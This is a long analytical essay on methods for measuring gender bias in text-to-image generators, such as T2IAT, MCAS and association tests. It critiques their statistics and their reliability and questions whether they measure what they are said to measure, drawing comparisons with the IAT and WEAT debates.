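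The generator may also ignore the gendered word. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen-Image, an open image generator, drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation" and still drew a man in every sampled picture for "a woman mover helping with relocation". In T2IAT, both comparison sets for movers would then consist of men. The neutral pictures would be about equally similar to both sets, so a very strong stereotype would score close to zero.

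The mover is an extreme example of a common problem. The benchmark contains 1,831 scenes, each with a neutral prompt, one that adds a stereotypical attribute and one that adds the opposite attribute. In scenes where all three neutral pictures showed the stereotype, 97% of the pictures for the stereotypical prompt were correct. For the opposite prompt, only 54% were correct, and 31% still showed the stereotype. If similarity depended on that attribute alone, the association score would shrink to 0.97 − 0.31 = 0.66 of its proper size. These rates cover race, profession and other attributes as well as gender, so the loss for gender could be larger or smaller. Stable Diffusion 3 did worse. In the scenes where its own default was strongest, 47.6% of the pictures that should have contradicted the stereotype showed it.

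A score can also differ from zero because one comparison set is more varied than the other. Suppose the average similarity is 0.80 between two pictures of men, 0.84 between two pictures of women, and 0.76 between a picture of a man and one of a woman. A neutral picture of a man then scores 0.80 − 0.76 = +0.04, and one of a woman scores 0.76 − 0.84 = −0.08. A generator that draws both equally often averages −0.02 and appears to lean towards women, only because the pictures of women are more alike. Subtracting the score for a second concept removes this error only if the second concept has the same imbalance.

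T2IAT can miss differences in how a generator portrays men and women, because it measures whether the neutral pictures look more like the "man" or the "woman" versions of a scene, not how far apart those versions are. If half the neutral pictures look like the "man" versions and half like the "woman" versions, the scores largely cancel, however stereotyped each half is.

### The results for Stable Diffusion 2.1

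Wang and colleagues ran eight tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Six used pleasant and unpleasant as the poles, and two used male and female. Newer models have replaced Stable Diffusion 2.1, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

The flower test checked the method against a preference that almost everyone shares, for flowers over insects. The neutral prompts were "a photo of" followed by one of 25 flowers or 25 insects, and the comparison prompts added pleasant or unpleasant words. Neutral flower pictures were closer to their pleasant versions than neutral insect pictures were to theirs (S = 0.033, d = 1.492, p < 0.001). This result, which a count could not have produced, is some evidence that the procedure can detect a familiar association, but it doesn't establish that the procedure works for gender.

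The two gender tests gave different verdicts.

| Test | S | p | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 0.026 | below 0.001 | 0.639 |
| Science and arts | 0.019 | 0.200 | 0.193 |

Career pictures were more strongly associated with men than family pictures were, with a medium effect size. For science and arts, Wang and colleagues conclude that the model lacks the bias found in people, but the data are too weak to establish this. Nine science words and eight arts words, with ten pictures each, would give 90 and 80 neutral pictures, and a 95% interval for d from about −0.1 to 0.5. A medium effect is therefore nearly as compatible with the result as no effect. The interval would be wider still because pictures for the same word are not fully independent. UC Santa Cruz, however, reported that the model associated science with males and art with females, without mentioning that the difference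 was not significant.

The results of the two tests are also closer than d suggests, since the gap in science, 0.019, is almost three quarters of the gap in careers. Dividing S by d gives a standard deviation of about 0.10 for science and arts but only 0.04 for career and family. Much of the difference in d therefore comes from how widely the scores of individual pictures varied, which readers can't see if an auditor reports only d.

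For occupations, the team dropped the second concept and examined the association scores directly. They generated 100 neutral pictures, 100 of men and 100 of women for each occupation, and published the distributions for eight occupations. Programmers and pharmacists leaned most towards men. Elementary school teachers, librarians, announcers and chemists leaned towards women on average, while chefs and police were about neutral.

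Some of these results fit the usual stereotypes and others do not. Most people think of police work as strongly male, but its score is neutral. That score may be correct, but T2IAT would also produce it if the generator tended to draw men even when the prompt asked for a policewoman. A count of the men and women in the police pictures could settle the matter, but the paper does not give one.

### From text to image

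Wang and colleagues also asked whether the generator strengthens associations already present in the prompt. They computed the association score again with text embeddings, comparing the neutral prompt with its gendered versions, and compared the result with the image score. For programmers, the score went from −0.0039 in the text to 0.0186 in the images. They call this amplification and report it for most occupations, including teachers, librarians and chemists.

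The score for programmers became almost five times as large in magnitude, but it also changed sign. The prompt leaned very slightly towards women and the pictures leaned towards men, so "reversal" is a better word for the change. The same happened with chefs.

The size of the change is hard to interpret because one score compares prompts that differ by one word, and the other compares pictures that differ in people, rooms and lighting. CLIP's training matched pictures with captions, but did not make a gap of 0.01 between texts equivalent to a gap of 0.01 between pictures. Stable Diffusion 2.1 also encodes its prompts with OpenCLIP, a separately trained version of CLIP, whereas the measurements used OpenAI's CLIP. If the text scores also came from OpenAI's CLIP, they do not describe the embeddings that guided the generator. A change of sign is more informative than a change of size, although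 a text score as small as −0.0039 may not differ reliably from zero.

### Combining four association scores

*Multimodal Composite Association Score* (Mandal, Leavy and Little, 2023) added text to the main measurement. Its score, MCAS, represents both the target and the two genders in pictures and in words, which gives four combinations.

| Component | The target appears as | Men and women appear as |
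|---|---|---|
| Image–image (II) | Generated pictures | Generated pictures |
| Image–text prompt (ITP) | The prompt | Generated pictures |
| Image–text attributes (ITA) | Generated pictures | Words such as "he" and "she" |
| Text–text (TT) | The prompt | Words such as "he" and "she" |

Each component is the average association score of the target's items, with positive values for men and negative ones for women. MCAS is their sum:

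MCAS = II + ITP + ITA + TT

The 28 targets are ten occupations, six sports, six objects and six scenes. Earlier research had linked half of them, such as engineer, rugby player and a person fixing a car, to men, and the other half, such as nurse, gymnast and a person using a hair drier, to women. Each model generated 20 pictures per target. It also generated 128 pictures of men and women of various ages, which served as the comparison set for all 28 targets.

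Unlike T2IAT, the design by Mandal and colleagues follows WEAT in using one comparison set throughout. This takes fewer pictures, since each new target requires only 20 more. Each target also has its own score, so a male default across all targets would be visible instead of canceling out. But Mandal and colleagues report neither a significance test nor an effect size, so it is hard to tell whether badminton's score of −0.01 differs from zero.

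Adding the components also creates problems. Two of them, ITP and TT, do not use the pictures that the generator drew for the target, and TT depends only on the encoder and the chosen words. A generator could draw neutral nurses and still get a score for "nurse" that leans towards women, because CLIP places the prompt near "she". Components that lean in opposite directions can cancel out. The sum also gives all four equal weight, although similarities between pictures, between texts and between a picture and a text are not on a common scale. The separate components would be more useful than the total, and II alone is the closest to what T2IAT measures.

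Even so, nearly all the scores have the expected sign. The follow-up paper, *Generated Bias* (Mandal, Leavy and Little, 2024), lists a score for each target. For DALL-E 2, all 14 targets associated with men were positive and all 14 associated with women were negative. For Stable Diffusion 2, the only exception was snowboarding, at −0.01. The scores largest in magnitude were −0.13 for housekeeper in DALL-E 2 and −0.14 for beautician in Stable Diffusion 2. Among the targets associated with men, cricket in DALL-E 2 reached 0.12.

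In the 2023 results, associations with women were stronger than those with men. DALL-E 2 averaged −0.073 for female targets and 0.052 for male ones. Mandal and colleagues also suggest, cautiously, that Stable Diffusion may be the more biased of the two models. Its published average for female targets, −0.3025, is four times as strong as DALL-E 2's but appears to be a misprint. It depends on a value of −0.98 for women's occupations, which is about eight times as large as any other category average, and the paper's average of −0.02 for all occupations is possible only if the true value is near −0.1. If the value is −0.098, the average for female targets becomes about −0.08, and the typical strength of association, ignoring sign, is about 0.06 in both models. In the 2024 list, DALL-E 2 has the stronger score for 14 targets, Stable Diffusion for nine, and they tie on five.

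### Why the amplification ratio jumps

The four components were also meant to show where in the process bias arises. CLIP first turns the prompt into an embedding, and the diffusion process then turns the embedding into a picture. Mandal and colleagues use TT as a measure of bias in the first stage and II as a measure of bias in the finished pictures. Diffusion bias, δ, is the difference between their sizes:

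δ = | |II| − |TT| |

If TT is −0.01 and II is −0.06, δ is 0.05. But δ would also be 0.05 if the two scores were swapped and the diffusion process had removed most of the bias. If TT were +0.03 and II −0.03, δ would be zero, although the association had switched from men to women. A signed difference, II − TT, would distinguish these cases.

Bias amplification, α, is a ratio. It compares the two scores that mix pictures and text with the score for text alone:

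α = | (ITP + ITA) / (2 × TT) |

The 2 is there because the numerator contains two scores. A value of 1 is supposed to mean that converting text to images left the bias unchanged, and a value of 3 that the conversion tripled it.

For gymnasts, α was 26.06 in DALL-E 2 and 26.02 in Stable Diffusion 2. For farmers in DALL-E 2, it was 1.06. The paper doesn't list the four components for each target, but MCAS, δ and α are enough to estimate them, assuming II has the same sign as MCAS. These are the estimates for DALL-E 2, ignoring sign.

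| | Farmer | Gymnast |
|---|---|---|
| Published MCAS | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Published δ | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Text–text score (TT), reconstructed | about 0.019 | about 0.0002 |
| ITP + ITA, reconstructed | about 0.041 | about 0.010 |
| Published α | 1.06 | 26.06 |

The mixed scores for gymnasts are only about a quarter as large as those for farmers, but the ratio α is 25 times as large because its denominator, the text score, is about a hundredth of the farmers' score. With the same pictures, α would have been about 13 if the gymnasts' text score had been 0.0004 instead of 0.0002, and about 50 if it had been 0.0001. At zero, α is undefined. Slightly different wording for the prompt or a different version of CLIP could easily change a score by 0.0001.

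This undermines the paper's most striking comparison. In DALL-E 2, α averaged 10.0 for targets associated with women and 1.47 for those associated with men, and Mandal and colleagues conclude that the model amplifies bias more for the female targets. The same reconstruction gives very small text scores for shopping (α = 22.61) and beauticians (16.77). The high average therefore reflects how close to neutral the female prompts were in CLIP at least as much as the generator's behavior. The paper gives the corresponding average for male targets in Stable Diffusion as 3.15, which can't be right because the highest individual value is 2.87. The listed values average 1.70.

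Diffusion bias avoids this problem because it has no denominator. In both models, it averaged 0.05 for the female targets and 0.01 for the male ones. For gymnasts, the text score was almost zero, while the image score was about 0.05 towards women. This is better evidence that something after the text encoder adds to the association, though it still depends on text and image similarities being comparable. Both models have an overall average diffusion bias of 0.03, so the conclusion that Stable Diffusion 2 is more prone to bias than DALL-E 2 has little support.

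### Association tests in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has kept the comparison of neutral and gendered prompts but changed where the measurement takes place. Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025), in *SCALEX*, do not encode finished pictures. They read the activity in the middle layer of the generator's own denoising network while it processes a prompt. For each profession they compute

Δ = distance(female prompt, neutral prompt) − distance(male prompt, neutral prompt)

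where distance grows as cosine similarity falls. A positive Δ means that the neutral prompt is closer to the male version. An add-on lets the generator predict the final picture in a single step, which gives one stable set of activity per prompt, and averaging over several random starts removes accidental details.

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, chefs, construction workers and police officers were closer to the male version, while teachers were more balanced. Two of these results differ from T2IAT's, which found chefs and police neutral in Stable Diffusion 2.1. Both the model and the method changed, so it is unclear which is responsible. Zeng and colleagues compared their results with a count of men and women, using CLIP to classify pictures from the neutral prompts. The professions that leaned towards men internally were also those with the fewest pictures of women.

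They also tested whether the wording of the gendered prompt matters, which T2IAT's authors did not. They replaced "female doctor" and "male doctor" with five alternatives and correlated the scores across professions:

| Alternative wording | Correlation with "female" and "male" |
|---|---|
| "Woman" and "man" | 0.92 |
| "A doctor who is a woman" and "who is a man" | 0.86 |
| First names, such as Sarah and John | 0.85 |
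| "She is a doctor" and "he is a doctor" | 0.84 |
| "Ms." and "Mr." with a surname | 0.72 |

The ranking of professions therefore stays similar under most changes of wording. Titles match the original wording least well, and the researchers suspect that they are a weaker signal of gender in picture captions. They add that first names also suggest an age or a region. When a trait such as age or style consistently accompanies one gender, they treat it as part of what the model has learned. To identify these traits, they rank descriptive prompts by which of the two versions each prompt lies closer to. This partly answers the complaint that an association score doesn't show what caused it. The researchers repeated the experiments on SDXL, but the method needs access to a model's internal activity, so outsiders can't apply it to commercial generators.

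Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *How Bias Binds*, measure the gender associations of individual words in a prompt. They generate 1,000 pictures of women and 1,000 of men from simple prompts, average the CLIP embeddings of each group separately, and measure how similar each word is to the two averages. In "an assistant wearing a pink hat", the word "pink" was close to the women's average, while "hat" was close to the men's. A count for "an assistant" would not show that adding a pink hat might change the result. The comparison resembles the ITP component of MCAS, and like ITP it does not measure the pictures that the prompt produces. Li and colleagues use the score to guide a method for reducing bias in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but they judge the method by the gender balance of the generated pictures, with 200 for each occupation.

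The most recent of these tests, by Dai and colleagues, covers a newer generator, Qwen-Image. It uses CLIP to compare pictures from a neutral prompt with pictures from the stereotypical and opposite prompts for the same scene. All three pictures start from the same random noise, which should prevent some of the accidental differences that T2IAT relies on averaging to remove.

Their full collection contained 4,705 scenes based on stereotypes from two existing datasets of sentences, and the average CLIP lean towards the stereotype was practically zero (−0.003). The researchers then used two vision-language models to select the 1,831 scenes in which the neutral pictures leaned towards the stereotype, and there the average CLIP lean was +0.046. CLIP had no part in the selection, so the increase is evidence that it detects some of the same differences as the other two models. The positive average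 is only weak evidence about Qwen-Image in general, because the team chose the scenes for their bias.

For the 370 gender scenes among those selected, d was 0.51. This d is the average lean divided by the standard deviation of the leans, with no second concept to subtract. T2IAT's 0.639 for careers and families measures something different, so the two numbers do not show whether Qwen-Image is more or less biased than Stable Diffusion 2.1.

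*VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) extended the approach to video. Dai and colleagues tested two leading commercial image generators, GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, but only with neutral prompts and a vision-language model that rated each picture from 0 to 5 for stereotyping. GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49 and Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.16, compared with 3.39 for Qwen-Image. An association score would have required three times as many pictures, because it also uses the other two prompts, and the team generated those additional pictures only for Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.

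## The case that neither number has yet been validated

Auditors call both the share of women and the association score measures of gender bias. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that such a label needs evidence. Social scientists call a quantity that nobody can observe directly a construct. Socioeconomic status, for example, is a construct that researchers infer from income, education or occupation, and each choice involves assumptions. Gender bias is also a construct, so a number said to measure it could accurately measure something else.

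For example, some US health care programs that offer extra help to patients with complex needs chose those patients by predicting the cost of their care. But Black patients had less access to care, so their past costs were lower than those of equally sick white patients, and only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black. Even accurate cost data would not make cost a good measure of need.

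Jacobs and Wallach ask for evidence that a measure is reliable, meaning that similar inputs give similar results. They also want it to agree with established measures of the same construct (convergent validity), avoid undue correlation with measures of other things (discriminant validity), and predict related facts that did not go into it (predictive validity). They treat validity as a matter of degree.

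Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply this framework to generative AI and stress that, before choosing an instrument, the researcher has to narrow a concept's possible meanings to an explicit definition that specifies what to observe. A proportion count with a stated target does this fairly well. Dong and Wang accept that counting the people perceived as women may be enough to measure some harms of representation. On that narrow definition, counting is a little like measuring height. The difficulty starts when an auditor infers from "23% of these people look like women" that "this generator is biased".

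The choice between parity and the workforce as a target also belongs to this step. Jacobs and Wallach discuss a similar dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Its critics called it unfair because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker called it fair because a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both calculations were right, and the dispute was about what fairness requires. Similarly, more accurate counting will not settle whether the target should be parity or the workforce.

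T2IAT defines what it measures less precisely. Wang and colleagues do not specify which features of a picture should affect the score, so it is hard to say whether a difference in scores caused by warm lighting is a success or an error.

Such gaps are common in AI evaluation. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half either used a contested definition of the concept they measured or gave no definition, and slightly under half reported no validation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

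### Whether a second measurement gives the same result

One New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 on a computed measure of effectiveness and 96 the following year. Jacobs and Wallach use the case to illustrate poor retest reliability, since the teacher is very unlikely to have changed that much.

Counts of men and women do well on reliability, the simplest part of validation. An auditor can run the prompt again, and the expected sampling error is easy to calculate. Classifier error adds to it, but people mostly agree about what generated pictures show. In *ContextBias* (2026), three annotators answered 23 questions about each of 120 sets of ten images. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

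For association scores, the nearest evidence comes from Dai and colleagues, who asked a vision-language model to rate how stereotypical each picture was, and then calculated whether the neutral picture's rating lay closer to that of the stereotypical picture or of its opposite. This "lean" correlated at 0.62 between two random starts of the same prompt. The reliability of an average over k starts is

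k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.62 between single starts, the average of three has a reliability of 0.83, and the average of ten would reach 0.94. Random noise is therefore manageable if auditors generate enough pictures. With only three per prompt, it still affects the results. In a sample of scenes selected for the benchmark, 86.6% leaned towards the stereotype on the original starts and 61.2% did on new ones. These leans come from a judge's ratings, and CLIP-based scores could be more or less stable. Wang and colleagues do not report retesting their CLIP-based scores.

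Changing the wording is a harder test. *BiAxisBias* (2026), which deals with language models, treats the wording and format of the questions as part of the measuring instrument. GPT Image 1.5's swing between "a human being" and "someone" shows why this matters for images. Dai and colleagues also had Stable Diffusion 3 draw the same subjects in a bare template ("a photo of" the subject) and in a scene. The average squared difference in lean between template and scene was 0.198, compared with 0.095 when they shuffled the labels. Some scene descriptions contained hints, but the difference remained (0.167 compared with 0.097) for those in which another model had found none. Although their subjects cover race, profession and other attributes as well as gender, an auditor who has counted nurses in "a photo of a nurse" should still be wary of making claims about nurses in general.

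A difference in results between prompts can be a sign of unreliability or a fact about the generator, depending on what the auditor claims. It is not an error if the auditor is describing only one prompt. But if the auditor is describing the generator, the choice of prompt is a source of error just as random noise is, and few audits include it in their margins of error.

### Whether different measures agree

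Testing convergent validity properly requires an already validated measure, and none exists for gender bias in images. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement between unvalidated measures can give false confidence. Other crime-prediction models may agree with COMPAS simply because they all use arrests as a stand-in for crimes. Image audits run a similar risk. Zeng and colleagues found that their internal association scores matched a count of men and women, but they used CLIP to count, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 also encodes its prompts with a CLIP text encoder.

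Dai and colleagues provide a more independent comparison, between the CLIP lean and the leans from two vision-language judges, Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4. Across individual pictures, the CLIP lean had a correlation of 0.22 with Qwen3-VL's and 0.25 with Gemma-4's, while the two judges' leans had a correlation of 0.45 with each other. Noise in single pictures lowers all three figures. If the CLIP and Qwen3-VL leans both had a reliability of 0.62, removing the noise would raise their correlation from 0.22 to about 0.35, which is still weak. The figures may also be lower because the team kept only scenes that leaned towards the stereotype. On average over the 370 gender scenes, the three measures do agree in direction, with d = 0.51 for CLIP, 0.86 for Qwen3-VL and 0.42 for Gemma-4. For nationality, Gemma-4 leans the opposite way from the other two, with d = −0.37, compared with 0.34 for CLIP and 0.58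 for Qwen3-VL.

Low agreement with counts is a problem for defenders of association tests. According to a passage that Jacobs and Wallach quote, researchers distrust a new measure if it differs from the established one, and probably don't need it if it matches. T2IAT is meant to detect things that counts miss, so a difference from the count can't refute it. But its defenders then need other evidence that the extra differences it detects are bias and not, say, background color.

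Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, show how to look for such evidence. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. If tests of gender bias measure gender bias, two different gender tests should rank models more similarly than the gender and race parts of a single test do. They found the opposite, with rankings depending more on a test's design than on the group it was about.

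In one study, accuracy on BBQ, a widely used bias test, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may miss it because of prejudice or poor reasoning. T2IAT has a similar weakness in discriminant validity, because its score depends partly on how well the generator follows gendered prompts.

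Desai and colleagues do not conclude that all these benchmarks are bad. Weak correlations may mean that one name covers several different things. The Apgar score, for example, adds up five signs of a newborn's health that need not correlate with one another. The same could be true of the share of women and the style of their clothes.

This analysis requires more than two generators, but neither Wang and colleagues nor Mandal and colleagues tested more than two. Dai and colleagues compared four, which is still too few. An independent judge ranked their generators almost as the original judge had, with a rank correlation of 0.80, but two random rankings of four items agree at least that well one time in six.

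### What the scores should predict

There is some evidence that counts of neutral pictures predict where users will have trouble getting what they ask for. It comes from an experiment that Dai and colleagues designed for another purpose. They labeled the neutral pictures of 300 scenes by whether they showed the stereotype, then generated pictures for explicit requests from new random starts. In scenes where every neutral picture had shown the stereotype, requests that agreed with it succeeded 45.7 percentage points more often than requests that contradicted it. Where no neutral picture had shown it, the gap was −7.2 points, which is within the margin of error. This result is useful, although it covers all the benchmark's attributes and comes mostly from one model. The evidence about effects on viewers is much weaker, since Sim and colleagues found at most a small change in IAT scores after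 people saw counter-stereotypic pictures.

Association tests for machines are modeled on the IAT, whose predictive validity psychologists have debated for nearly two decades. The IAT's retest reliability is also modest. In a 2020 review, Greenwald and Lai put the average correlation between two sittings at about 0.50, so one sitting is a poor basis for judging an individual.

In 2009, Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues combined 122 research reports and found an average correlation of 0.27 between IAT scores and behavior, judgments or physiological responses. Questionnaires had a higher correlation overall (0.36), but the IAT had the higher one for attitudes to Black and white Americans (0.24 against 0.12). In 2013, Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues analyzed studies of racial and ethnic discrimination and found a correlation of about 0.15, no better than that of simple questionnaires. At that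 level, IAT scores account for about 2% of the variation in behavior.

Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek replied in 2015 that the two estimates differed mainly because Oswald's team had included correlations that no theory predicted. They added that even a small effect can have large social consequences if it applies to many people, or to the same person many times. Oswald's team answered that nobody had demonstrated those consequences.

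The largest later analysis, by Kurdi and colleagues in 2019, covered 217 reports and more than 36,000 participants. Most studies were too small, and both camps can find support in the results: the correlation averaged 0.37 in the 13 studies whose methods best suited the question and 0.02 in the six whose methods suited it least. The same year, Forscher and colleagues reviewed almost 500 experiments that tried to change implicit measures and found no sign that changing these measures changed behavior.

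Much of this dispute does not apply to image generators. Fatigue, practice and attempts to hide attitudes do not affect a model's results, and an auditor can sample the model thousands of times, so the IAT's modest retest reliability is no reason to expect the same of T2IAT. In 2017, Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg defended the IAT by arguing that it captures the associations present in a social environment, because averages over a region are steady even when individual scores are not. This defense suits models rather well, since embeddings trained on the writing of millions of people are also a kind of average.

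But the evidence in the IAT's favor doesn't carry over either. A correlation between reaction times and human behavior isn't evidence about cosines between CLIP embeddings. The word "implicit" doesn't carry over, because the IAT tries to reach associations that people can't or won't report, whereas a corpus mixes everything its writers expressed. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) makes this objection to WEAT, whose score it describes as a joint effect of explicit and implicit bias. If a generator has a private attitude behind its pictures, we don't know how to compare it with a stated one.

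### The objections to WEAT

The image tests derive directly from WEAT, which critics have examined more closely than any of the tests based on it. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) showed that the choice of attribute words can reverse the result. "Door" was more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". Both results had the maximum effect size of 2 and a p-value of zero.

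With one word per set, d is always 2 or −2, because the standard deviation is half the difference between the two target words' scores. For "dog" and "cat" with "womanly" and "manly", a raw difference of 0.001 was enough to produce a d of that size. The p-value of zero is also weaker evidence than it seems, because two target words can be split only two ways and WEAT's formula counts only splits with a strictly larger difference. The split with the larger difference therefore always gets p = 0. If the formula counted ties, p would be 0.5.

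Defenders of WEAT can reply that nobody should run it on single words, and that Caliskan and colleagues used whole sets of words from published experiments. This is a good answer to the charge of manipulation, since the door and the curtain are an extreme case. It answers the underlying worry less well, because a list that a psychologist wrote for American students is still only one of many possible lists.

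Ethayarajh and colleagues also proved that, for two common types of embedding, WEAT can find bias in a neutral word if one attribute word appears more often than the other. They concede that this rarely matters for pairs such as "man" and "woman", which are about equally common, but it could matter for "pleasant" and "unpleasant" words.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested WEAT's predictive validity directly. They raised and lowered the bias in word embeddings, measured it with WEAT, and built the embeddings into programs. One program identified whom a pronoun such as "she" refers to, and others detected hate speech in English or Spanish. WEAT scores correlated moderately well with the programs' bias in a handful of conditions, but in most the correlation was absent or negative. The team notes that WEAT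 took "a somewhat muddy logical journey" from being an indicator of bias in text to being a predictor.

*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) replied that the comparison had used different words for WEAT than for the applications' tests. When WEAT used words from those tests, it correlated moderately to highly with bias in the pronoun task, but still little or not at all with bias in hate speech detection. Even when the WEAT score was zero, a gap of about 0.1 remained on the pronoun task's 0-to-1 accuracy scale.

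Work on newer language models also casts doubt on whether association tests predict bias in applications. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that a variant of WEAT correlated strongly with bias in one application, but it compared only five models. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a strong correlation between an internal measure and application bias, and found that it fell to r² = 0.025 when the internal measure used a different dataset. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reached the conclusion stated in its title for language models.

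This counts most directly against scores taken from inside a generator or from its text encoder, which resemble the measures that failed. The gap between what is measured and how the model behaves is smaller for T2IAT, because it scores the finished pictures that users receive. But the prompts tested still need to match the intended use. A score for eight career words is some evidence of bias on those prompts and much weaker evidence of bias in an advertising campaign.

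### What d and p show in T2IAT's results

Besides the test of flowers and insects, Wang and colleagues ran five others with pleasant and unpleasant words as the poles. A positive S again means the first concept leaned more towards pleasant than the second.

| Test | S | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musical instruments and weapons | 0.015 | 0.528 | 0.118 |
| European American and African American names | 0.011 | 0.323 | 0.270 |
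| Light skin and dark skin | −0.025 | −1.237 | 0.019 |
| Straight and gay | 0.033 | 1.113 | 0.003 |
| Judaism and Christianity | −0.003 | −0.099 | 0.442 |

For instruments and weapons, dividing S by d gives a standard deviation of about 0.028, so the average instrument picture scored about half a standard deviation above the average weapon picture. If the scores follow bell curves, a random instrument picture scores higher than a random weapon picture about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

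As the science and arts test showed, d doesn't measure how large the difference is in the pictures. It doesn't measure harm either, since the largest effect in the study was the harmless preference for flowers over insects.

A p of 0.118 is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues still conclude from d that instruments have "a much stronger association with a positive valence", just after concluding from S that there is "little difference".

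The effect was medium-sized (d = 0.528) but not significant, even though the test used ten pictures of each of 25 instruments and 25 weapons, or 250 pictures per concept. If these pictures were independent samples, an effect of that size would give a p-value below one in ten million. The published p-value is what one would expect from about 18 independent pictures per concept.

The reason is probably that pictures from one prompt resemble each other. All ten pictures for "tuba" should contain a tuba, and if tubas happen to look cheerful to CLIP, all ten will score high. The tenth picture adds a little information about tubas and almost none about musical instruments. T2IAT's published formula takes account of this by shuffling prompts instead of single pictures. In general, if pictures from the same prompt have correlated scores, the number of independent pictures they are worth is

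n / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where n is the number of pictures, k the number per prompt and r the correlation.

The career and family test shows how much the p-value can depend on r. It had eight words per concept, so 80 pictures each. If r = 0.2, these are equivalent to about 29 independent pictures, and a d of 0.639 would have a p-value of roughly 0.02 or 0.03. If r = 0.5, they are equivalent to about 15, and p would be around 0.1. The published p is below 0.001, which requires more than 50 independent pictures. Either pictures for "salary" were hardly more similar to each other than to pictures for "office", or the calculation treated every picture as independent. The paper does not report enough to tell which.

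The same problem affects counts whenever an auditor pools pictures from several prompts and calculates the margin of error as if each picture came from a separate prompt. Dai and colleagues avoid it by resampling whole scenes, with all their pictures, to calculate their intervals.

Wang and colleagues write that their null result for religion "overturns" the religious stereotype documented by the IAT, but the result is too imprecise to do that. Each religion had four terms, which gave 40 pictures per concept. Even if all the pictures were independent, the 95% interval for d would run from about −0.5 to 0.3. Wang and colleagues also take the result to suggest that humans are fairly neutral towards the two religions, although the test involved no humans. The terms are also a problem for validity, because half the prompts name a building or a book ("synagogue" and "torah" for Judaism, "church"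 and "bible" for Christianity).

### The skin-tone result

The most surprising number in the table is the −1.237 for skin tone. It means pictures of light-skinned people were closer to their unpleasant versions, relative to their pleasant ones, than pictures of dark-skinned people were. Most people who take the skin-tone IAT show the opposite pattern, a preference for light skin. Wang and colleagues state the direction correctly but do not discuss why it differs from the human result.

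Chance is one possible explanation. The test used nine phrases per concept, and some of them are nearly identical, such as "light-skinned woman" and "light-skinned women". The study also ran eight tests, and a standard correction for that number lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.006. The result for straight and gay (p = 0.003) is below that threshold, but the result for skin tone (p = 0.019) is not.

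The effect could also be real but arise because the generator treats dark-skinned people worse under unpleasant prompts, not because it associates them with pleasantness. T2IAT compares each group's neutral pictures with pleasant and unpleasant versions of the same group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that neutral pictures of both groups have a similarity of 0.80 to their pleasant versions. Similarity to the unpleasant versions is 0.78 for light-skinned people and 0.755 for dark-skinned people, because words such as "murder" and "poverty" make the generator draw dark-skinned people much more harshly. The scores are then 0.02 and 0.045, and S is −0.025, which equals the published value.

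The table also allows a rough check on convergent validity. European American names were more strongly associated with pleasant than African American names were, which matches the usual finding in people but is the opposite of the skin-tone result. The names result is far from significant, so the two don't strictly contradict each other, but they hardly support each other either. The missing validation matters most here, because readers who take the expected flower result as a sign that the method works have no independent way to tell whether the unexpected skin-tone result is a discovery or a fault in the test.

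At least one later paper misreports T2IAT's skin-tone result. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, the February 2026 audit of GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, cites T2IAT as showing that Stable Diffusion reproduces human biases, "including associations between lighter skin and positive valence". T2IAT's skin-tone test found the reverse. The closest support in the table is the test of names, which did not measure skin tone and had a p-value of 0.27. The mistake is only in the audit's review of earlier work and does not affect its own counts.

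## What a balanced count can hide about traits and crime

Suppose an auditor asks a generator for 100 pictures of "a person on a city street at night" and gets 50 men and 50 women. The genders are balanced, but 20 of the men (40%) are in handcuffs, compared with 2 of the women (4%). Counting handcuffs within each gender would reveal this gap of 36 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 21 to 51.

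*Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation*, a survey by Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), names the two biases that this example separates. Context-to-gender bias means that neutral prompts do not yield men and women with equal probability, a definition that makes parity the target. Gender-to-context bias means that the gender word in a prompt significantly changes the rest of the picture, such as the objects or the background. The street pictures show a great deal of gender-to-context bias but no context-to-gender bias. The survey defines gender-to-context bias for gendered prompts, but comparing the men and women generated from one neutral prompt addresses the same issue. Of the 22 evaluations in the survey's table, 16 record the gender of the people shown, and the other six record something else, such as objects, clothes or whether a safety filter flags the picture.

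The two biases are easy to mix up. Suppose a generator draws 80 men and 20 women and puts handcuffs on a fifth of each. Then 16 men and 4 women wear handcuffs, so men make up 80% of the people in handcuffs even though the rate is the same for both genders. An auditor who reported only the gender split among people in handcuffs would mistake a shortage of women for a link between men and crime. Reporting both the share of women and the rate of handcuffs within each gender avoids this mistake.

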